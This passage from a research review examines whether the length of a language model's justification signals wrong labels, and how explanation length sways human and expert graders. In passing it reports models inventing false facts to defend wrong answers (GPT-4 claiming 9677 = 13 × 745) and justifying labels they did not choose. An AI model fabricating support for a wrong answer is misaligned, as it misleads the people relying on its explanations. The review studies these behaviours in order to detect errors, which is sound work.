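The results also don't divide clearly by whether the explanation came before or after the answer. The ophthalmology replies, which usually reasoned first, give AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.83 for Moëll and colleagues' study of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, but that study had only seven wrong answers, so one or two different answers could change the figure considerably. No study in the table had the same model answer the same questions in both orders and compared the lengths. The classroom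 study is the only one that probably measured justifications alone, and the only one whose published figures don't allow an AUROC to be calculated.

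## What could make justifications for wrong labels longer or shorter

A justification is written after its label, so its length cannot affect whether the label is right. Any difference in length between justifications for right and wrong labels must have another cause. Several causes are plausible, and some would make justifications for wrong labels longer while others would make them shorter. Researchers have mostly studied these causes in short answers and chains of thought, so the evidence for justifications is indirect.

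### Uncertainty

A model may write a longer justification when it is uncertain about a label, because it hedges, restates the question or lists alternatives. These labels are also more often wrong, so wrong labels would tend to have longer justifications.

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) called this behaviour "verbosity compensation" and looked for it in 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 410 to 500 questions for each of five datasets, all with correct answers of at most three words. The prompt asked for the most concise answer possible, and any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose. For example, one model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries.

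The rate of verbose answers varied widely. Llama-3-70B gave them 13.6% of the time on average, while GPT-4o averaged 29.4% over all five datasets. The abstract reports 50.4% for GPT-4, but that is GPT-4o's rate on a single dataset.

The researchers scored each answer by recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The table gives the average recall of the 14 models in percent.

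| Dataset | Concise answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper (research papers) | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| LongBench (facts from several texts) | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| NQ30 (an answer hidden among 30 documents) | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.8 | 53.1 |

Verbose answers scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, even though extra words can't lower recall. In the four models tested for uncertainty, longer answers were also more uncertain, and uncertainty rose sharply at about three tokens. In one example, the model's probabilities were spread unusually evenly across possible first words. Zhang, Das and Zhang suggest that in such cases a model starts with a safe but uninformative word, and it has to keep writing because the answer can't end there.

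They also passed questions to a stronger model when a weaker one gave a verbose answer. This gave better results than choosing between the two models at random for the same cost.

However, the study compared answers to different questions, so harder questions may explain both the extra words and the mistakes. It also measured the length of the answer itself and counted four tokens as verbose, but a justification needs more than four tokens.

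Later results give the idea only limited support. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared three types of question designed to create different kinds of uncertainty. Each model's answers were about the same length for all three types, but answer length differed clearly between models. So changing the source of uncertainty doesn't necessarily change the length, although this comparison was not between right and wrong answers.

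In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) made questions more uncertain by removing a key detail. For example, they replaced a question about which tribe Geronimo led with "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave five models 142 questions in both forms. When the models attempted an answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0% with the detail removed. But the share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could easily be chance.

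Overall, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones contained a hedge. If hedging added five words to each of those answers, the average wrong answer would be only 0.7 words longer than the average right one, so hedging alone is unlikely to produce a large difference in length. It was also a weak sign of errors, with an AUROC of 0.56.

### Invented support for a wrong answer

A model that has already given a wrong answer may invent facts to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and they justified every wrong answer.

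For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Asking the models to reason first eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 7.4% for primes and 27.8% for routes. So the models were often able to answer correctly but failed to because they answered before reasoning.

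Zhang, Press and colleagues did not compare lengths, but their examples suggest that whether right or wrong answers get longer justifications depends on the question. No route existed in any of the airline questions, so a wrong "yes" needed an invented route, which took five flights in one printed example, while a right "no" needed only a sentence. If a route did exist, the right answer would need the list of flights. A length difference could therefore come from what each label requires the model to describe, even if inventing a fact takes no more words than reporting one.

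Models readily justify labels they did not choose. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, gave four models 500 pairs of sentences and asked them to explain each of the three possible labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. The prompt allowed the models to decline if a label had no reasonable justification, but they explained an average of 2.87 to 3.00 labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for human experts.

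The models gave explanations lower validity scores when they could compare them. Llama-3.3-70B gave its explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when it rated them one at a time, but 0.65 when it rated all of its explanations for a pair together.

The prompt can also forbid the model to disagree with the label. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), language models had to explain an automatic detector's decisions about the causes of 260 incidents. The detector was wrong about 26 of them. Every explanation that passed the study's checks gave the cause the detector had chosen, as the prompt required. A model that follows this rule can't write a long correction or a short refusal, either of which would make errors easier to spot.

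### Missing facts and misleading details

If a model lacks the facts that support an answer, it may leave them out, which shortens the justification, or add irrelevant steps, which lengthens it. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) reports both missing facts and irrelevant steps. The researchers gave models questions that required several facts, along with the correct answers, and asked why those answers were right. They then compared the explanations with reference reasoning. The test included questions that each model had answered correctly on its own and questions it had got wrong.

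The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions that the model could answer. Common faults were missing key facts, faulty reasoning and unnecessary steps. Supplying the relevant evidence helped considerably on one set of questions but less consistently on the other. Because every explanation was for a correct answer, these faults can occur without a wrong label. An average length could also hide them if omissions shorten some explanations by as much as unnecessary steps lengthen others.

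Misleading details in the item may also affect the length of a justification for a wrong label. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedia-style descriptions, and explain each label. A simpler classifier identified which words in each text supported a label and which contradicted it. When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned more of the contradicting words and fewer of the supporting ones.

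Length alone can't explain this pattern, since a longer explanation would tend to mention more words of both kinds. But the paper also describes the words as supporting or contradicting the label the classifier chose. If the classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, a word that "contradicted" the right label may have been good evidence for the wrong one. The explanation would then be citing a word that led DeepSeek-R1 to the wrong label.

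If an item has conflicting details, a model could choose the wrong label and then write a longer justification to try to account for them. But it could also write a shorter one that mentions only the misleading detail. Patil's results are about which words appear and do not favour either possibility.

### Categories, inputs, models and prompts

Some categories need longer justifications because there is more to describe, as Ahtisham and colleagues suggested for "Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas". A long input can lengthen a justification by giving the model more to quote or summarise. If the model also makes more errors on those categories or inputs, wrong labels will have longer justifications on average.

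The category with the shortest explanations from one model can have the longest from another. *FactPICO* (2024) compared explanations of whether summaries accurately described parts of a medical trial. GPT-4's explanations averaged 63 tokens for the trial's findings and 65 to 83 for the other parts, such as the patients or the treatment. Explanations from Alpaca, a smaller model, averaged 45 tokens for the findings and 28 to 33 for the other parts. Subtracting a single average for each category would therefore not make the two models comparable.

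In *EVADE*, the average justification ranged from 16.2 words for Qwen2.5-7B to 22.4 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 13.9 for the human experts. The six-word gap between models could easily hide a difference of two or three words between justifications for right and wrong labels.

Training also affects how long a model's answers usually are. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution and two right ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. An older reward model was more likely to score the right solution above the wrong one when the right solution was long. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored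 a short wrong solution above a long right one.

Training with the older reward model would encourage longer text whether or not the label was right, so it would not by itself create a difference in length between justifications for right and wrong labels. All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. Training with such scores could remove the extra words that would otherwise show that a justification was uncertain.

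The prompt can change an explanation's length for reasons unrelated to the item. In a separate test by Sadi and colleagues, models answered 50 medical questions with or without a phrase identifying the user as a patient, physician or researcher. Any such phrase made the answers about 45% longer. Siegel and colleagues found that example explanations in a prompt also affect length. Models without instruction training wrote explanations about as long as the human-written examples, whether the examples were longer or shorter than the explanations instruction-trained models wrote on their own.

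A word limit can reduce the difference in length between justifications for right and wrong labels. If a model would write 22 words for a right label and 26 for a wrong one, a strict limit of 20 could make the two equal, even though the cause of the difference would remain.

### A worked example of confounding

Suppose a model assigns 1,500 labels in two categories. Category A is easy to recognise and takes few words to justify, while category B is harder and takes more. Within each category, every justification has the same length.

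| Category | Right labels | Wrong labels | Words per justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 90 | 15 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 25 |

The average length for all wrong labels is

$$\frac{90 \times 15 + 300 \times 25}{390} = 22.7 \text{ words},$$

compared with

$$\frac{810 \times 15 + 300 \times 25}{1{,}110} = 17.7 \text{ words}$$

for right ones. The pooled AUROC is 0.75, which looks like a useful signal. Within each category, however, it is exactly 0.5, because right and wrong labels have justifications of the same length. Flagging every justification over 20 words would simply select all of category B. Half of those labels are wrong, but anyone could find them more easily by looking at the category name.

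Now suppose that justifications for wrong labels are two words shorter in both categories, at 13 words in A and 23 in B. The pooled average for wrong labels falls to 20.7 words, which is still three words longer than the average for right ones. The pooled AUROC is 0.56, so labels with longer justifications still seem slightly more likely to be wrong. But within each category, every wrong label now has a shorter justification than every right one, so anyone who knew the category could identify every error by length. Someone who relied on the pooled result would instead look for errors among the longer justifications.

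This kind of effect occurs in real data. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the time people spent on 400 visual puzzles. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones took about 27% longer than failed ones. With all the puzzles combined, the two took almost the same time, because people solved easier puzzles faster and more often.

### A study that could separate the causes

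In a better study, researchers would first ask each model for a label without mentioning an explanation. They would then include that label with the item in a new request for a justification. This would ensure that the label came first and that the request for an explanation couldn't change it. The researchers should turn off hidden reasoning where possible and record its length where they can't.

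Researchers should average the lengths of several justifications for each label, perhaps five, because length varies by chance between attempts. The five count as one observation in the analysis because they all defend the same label, which is either right or wrong.

For some items, the researchers could also ask the same model to justify a label it did not choose. Each of these items would then have one justification for a right label and one for a wrong label, so differences in length and difficulty between items would not affect the comparison. They should analyse assigned labels separately from the model's own, because the model may justify a wrong label differently when it did not choose that label.

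The data from Zuo and colleagues could give an early indication of whether justifications for wrong labels differ in length. The data include explanations for nearly every possible label, and human experts checked their own labels. But the prompt asked for every distinct explanation, and the researchers removed some responses in which a model said the label did not fit, so the results might differ from those for a single ordinary justification.

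Each model should also write justifications under several word limits, such as 15, 30 and 60 words, and with no limit. Since the labels stay the same, any change in AUROC would come from the text. Different results would point to different causes:

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Labels that change when the model repeats the task have longer justifications, even when they are right |
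| Invented support | False statements account for most of the extra words in justifications for wrong labels |
| Missing facts | Giving the model the relevant facts reduces the difference in length |
| Category, model or input length | The difference disappears when the comparison holds these constant |

A regression can control for several of these factors together. Let $c_i$ be 1 if label $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, $L_i$ the average number of words in its justifications, and $N_i$ the number of words in the input. A simple version is

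$$\log\frac{P(c_i = 1)}{P(c_i = 0)} = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{category}} + \beta \log L_i + \delta \log N_i.$$

The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ adjust for differences in error rates between models and between categories. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether length still predicts correctness after these adjustments. A negative $\beta$ means that labels with longer justifications are less likely to be right.

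Suppose $\beta$ is −0.5 and a label with a 20-word justification has an 80% chance of being right. An otherwise similar label with a 23-word justification would have a 78.9% chance. A difference this small would rarely be a good reason to check one label before the other.

A single $\beta$ assumes that length is related to correctness in the same way across all categories and models. The researchers should also estimate $\beta$ separately for each category and model, since a positive value in one category could cancel out a negative value in another. They should allow for several models making the same mistake on one item, too.

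*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) used a similar adjustment for image classifiers. It treated the parts of an image sufficient for the classification as the explanation and measured their area. After the researchers accounted for differences between models, explanations of wrong classifications were larger than those of correct ones, by 2.6% on one set of images and 3.3% on another. Both differences were statistically significant but probably too small to be useful.

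Results can still be unstable after adding controls. On a set of relational-reasoning problems, Wang found that models' successful chains of thought were longer than failed ones when the analysis included only models, but shorter when it also included human data. Each model made only five to eight errors. A study of justifications would therefore need many wrong labels in every category and should report whether the result depends on which controls it uses.

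### Testing length on new data

To find out whether length helps people spot errors, the researchers should choose a length cut-off for each model and category on one set of items, then test it unchanged on new ones. They should also try it on a model and a category absent from the original data.

The test should compare length with two alternatives, stated confidence and agreement. For stated confidence, the model would rate how likely its saved label is to be right. In *Why Don't You Know?*, this rating came after the answer, so that every measure applied to the same text. Here, the rating should come from a separate request, so that it can't influence the justification. For agreement, the model would label each item several times, and we would measure how often it gave the saved label.

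Agreement between repeated answers is less useful when there are few options. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), repeated answers to multiple-choice questions fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups with different meanings, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for open questions. If a model gives the same wrong label every time, agreement doesn't reveal the error. Length might still help in those cases, so the researchers should test whether combining it with the other measures finds errors that those measures miss.

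A label should count as correct if it matches the expert label, regardless of how persuasive its explanation is. Braun and colleagues cite research showing that a measure of uncertainty can look better or worse than it is when length also affects the grading.

The number of wrong labels limits the comparison's precision. With 200 wrong and 800 right labels from different items, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.045, so a result of 0.54 would be compatible with no signal. With ten times as many of each, the margin would be about 0.014.

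## How readers judge answers by the length of the explanation

People who check a model's answers may take a longer explanation as a sign that the answer is right. This would mislead them when length is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right, and more so when wrong labels have longer justifications than right ones, as they did for most of the teaching moves in the classroom study. Experiments suggest that longer explanations can make readers more confident without helping them find errors.

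### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with explanations written after the answer. They recorded a model's answer to each question, then gave the model the question and its answer and asked it to explain the answer. People read the question and the explanation, which repeated the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

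GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the experiment on length, 179 people judged 40 questions each. The researchers varied the length through the prompt. Without a length instruction, the median explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Asking for as few words as possible reduced this to 24 to 34 words. The shortest explanations gave no reasons and were single sentences of about nine words, such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Each length came in three versions, which expressed low, medium or high confidence.

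People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if confidence differs than if it does not. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against none. This is strong evidence that length affected confidence, but a Bayes factor does not measure the size of the effect.

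The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for people's confidence averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. Both AUROCs are close to chance (0.5), perhaps partly because the researchers assigned the confident and doubtful wording without regard to how confident the model was.

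The long and short versions also differed in content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of word count. In one example from the paper, GPT-3.5 correctly answered A to a physics question. When it was then asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, its explanation ended with "The correct answer is [D]."

### The calibration and discrimination gaps

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's confidence with the model's own. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". People were not shown these probabilities.

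*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people give a group of answers an average probability of 90% and only 60% are right, they are off by 30 points for that group. The *expected calibration error* averages such differences over bands of confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of ratings in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of ratings, conf is the average confidence in a band and acc is the share of answers in that band that were right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the same difference in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rates every answer at 55% when 55% are right has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

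| Measure | Model answering | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
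| AUROC (higher is better) | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. On trivia, they were almost as well calibrated as the model, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

For the last column, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed. This analysis combined all three lengths, so the improvement came from the wording. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with default explanations.

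Judging the model more accurately did not lead people to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most had no specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find the right one.

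### When explanations have a different effect

Adding an explanation does not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. One group saw no explanation, and the other two each saw a different kind. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. The experiment did not test the effect of the explanation's length.

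In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who compared responses side by side ranked those with a justification after the answer as the most trustworthy. When they rated each response on its own, this advantage disappeared, and the average rating was close to four out of five for every kind of response. People usually see one response at a time, so side-by-side rankings may exaggerate how much a justification affects trust in everyday use.

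Longer explanations can also help people judge answers. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) compared how well people judged a question-answering system's answers after reading explanations on a screen or hearing them aloud. Longer explanations worked better than concise ones on the screen but worse in speech. Listeners judged 68.1% of answers correctly when the system gave only its confidence, and 75.6% when it gave a short extract. A longer explanation was not significantly better than confidence alone. Listeners cannot easily go back over a long passage, which may explain the difference between screen and speech.

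### Medium-length explanations

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking items. One item asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each response had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were right. In the other seven, the researchers had kept the analysis but changed the conclusion to the wrong one.

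The responses were 42 to 150 words long. The researchers divided them into short, medium and long thirds and estimated how often people correctly judged the responses in each third. The table shows these estimates with 95% confidence intervals.

| GPT-5's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

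When the response was wrong, people did best with medium-length text. Even then, they caught only about half of the errors.

The study is too small to establish that medium length is best. It had seven wrong responses spread over three groups, an average of two or three per group, so one unusually obvious error could produce much of the difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for medium against short and 0.07 for medium against long. These values may be too low, because the analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between items but the paper mentions no similar adjustment for differences between people.

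The researchers also used GPT-5's responses at their original lengths instead of writing each explanation at three lengths, so differences in length may reflect differences between the items. They recommend a larger study with fixed lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words, and the same information at each length.

The planted errors also differed from many errors in justifications. The analysis was sound, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion contradicted it. One participant remarked that "there is a switch at the end". A justification written to defend a wrong label usually supports that label, so a reader would have to find a false fact or a bad argument, and the best length for that task could be different.

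### Arguments for and against an answer

The type of explanation may matter more than its length. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The participants had finished high school and knew some of the subject matter, but most could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

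The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with one addition, which was DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification written after the answer, or paired arguments for and against the answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the justifications and paired arguments.

| What people saw with the answer | Length limit in the prompt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
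|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | None | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 250 words | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification | 250 words | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 250 words for each side | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw paired arguments for both sides. Like the paired arguments, the summaries increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but by less. The chain of thought barely changed acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right ones by about 15 points. People judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time with either the chain of thought or the paired arguments, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the paired arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures are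 less clear-cut.

The main result, a 7.3-point reduction from paired arguments, may also be due to chance. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error is about 14 points if we treat the judgements as independent.

The experiment varied the type of explanation, and length varied with it. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they read the paired arguments than when they read the justification, even though the paired arguments could be twice as long. So more text does not always make people more accepting, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of length alone. A direct test would compare one-sided and two-sided explanations of equal length.

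The argument against an answer did not have to identify a real mistake. In one printed example, the answer to an integral was right, but the argument against it listed errors a solver could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Such a list may encourage people to check more carefully, or it may just make them more doubtful. Showing people arguments for and against an answer, instead of only a justification for it, reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by six.

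People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided justification helpful for understanding how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more often than any other type of explanation. But a different model had written that justification, without access to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

### Expert graders and length

If length influences readers, it can also distort research on length and correctness. Many studies ask experts to read a model's full answer and rate its accuracy. When longer answers get higher ratings, they may be more accurate, or their length may have impressed the experts. The second possibility is a *halo effect*, in which one feature of an answer affects how readers judge another.

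Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, found a very strong association. They asked five AI systems 26 questions based on a German guideline for hip replacement. Three orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which system had written each answer, agreed on an accuracy rating from 1 to 4 for each one.

Among answers to the same question, the odds of a higher accuracy rating were 16.2 times as great for each doubling of word count (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 38.7). If an answer had a 50% chance of reaching a given rating, one twice as long would have a 94% chance. The odds were still 10.3 times as great after adjusting for which system wrote the answer.

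Alalman and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that it cannot show that longer answers cause higher ratings. They mention a possible halo effect on the surgeons' separate ratings of comprehensiveness. The same concern applies to accuracy, since the surgeons rated both from the full text. But some short answers may have deserved their low scores. Consensus Premium, which answers from research papers, averaged 32 words and often left out or simplified core recommendations. Longer answers also did not always receive higher accuracy ratings, since GPT-4 was rated similarly to GPT-4o with 20% fewer words.

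A randomised experiment shows that padding alone can raise experts' ratings, although the texts were reviews of research papers, not model answers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) lengthened ten reviews from a machine-learning conference from an average of 268 words to 755 by adding material with no useful content, such as repeated headings and summaries or the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned each of 458 experienced reviewers an original or a padded version.

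The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings for completeness rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padding covered nothing new. Ratings for how well the reviewer understood the paper rose by only 0.25.

Other studies of model answers have found much weaker associations than the hip study. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated answers to questions from health workers in Rwanda. The odds of a higher rating rose by 20% for each additional standard deviation of length. The increase was the same when GPT-5 graded the answers, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the odds were multiplied by 3.38, so replacing human graders with a model can strengthen the association between length and rating. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, longer answers also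 tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.36), but this association came mainly from the answers written by human specialists.

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words and Gemini's and Claude's about 450, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. The answers in the hip study were much shorter, averaging 32 to 78 words depending on the system. An extra 30 words could supply a missing recommendation in a very short answer but might add little to one that already has 300. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also all received high accuracy ratings, which left little room for a difference.

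### Why an answer key helps

A fixed answer key avoids the halo effect because the explanation isn't used in grading. If the key gives B and the model chose B, the label is right, whether the justification has five words or 500. In the classroom study, experts assigned the labels before the models wrote anything, so the justifications could not influence the labels. Steyvers and colleagues likewise graded the trivia answers, which had a median length of two words, separately from the explanations.

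Suppose 85% of labels with short justifications are right, compared with 75% of those with long ones. Graders without an answer key accept every right label, but also a fifth of the wrong labels with short justifications and half of those with long ones. The measured accuracy would be 88% for short justifications (85 + 3) and 87.5% for long ones (75 + 12.5). The real ten-point difference would shrink to half a point, and a slightly stronger bias would make labels with long justifications look more accurate.

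An answer key can still contain mistakes, and these may be related to the length of the justifications, since an ambiguous item could lead both the experts to choose the wrong label and the model to write more. But the length of a justification cannot change the key. When no key exists, researchers can get some of the same protection by having experts choose their own labels before they see the model's text.
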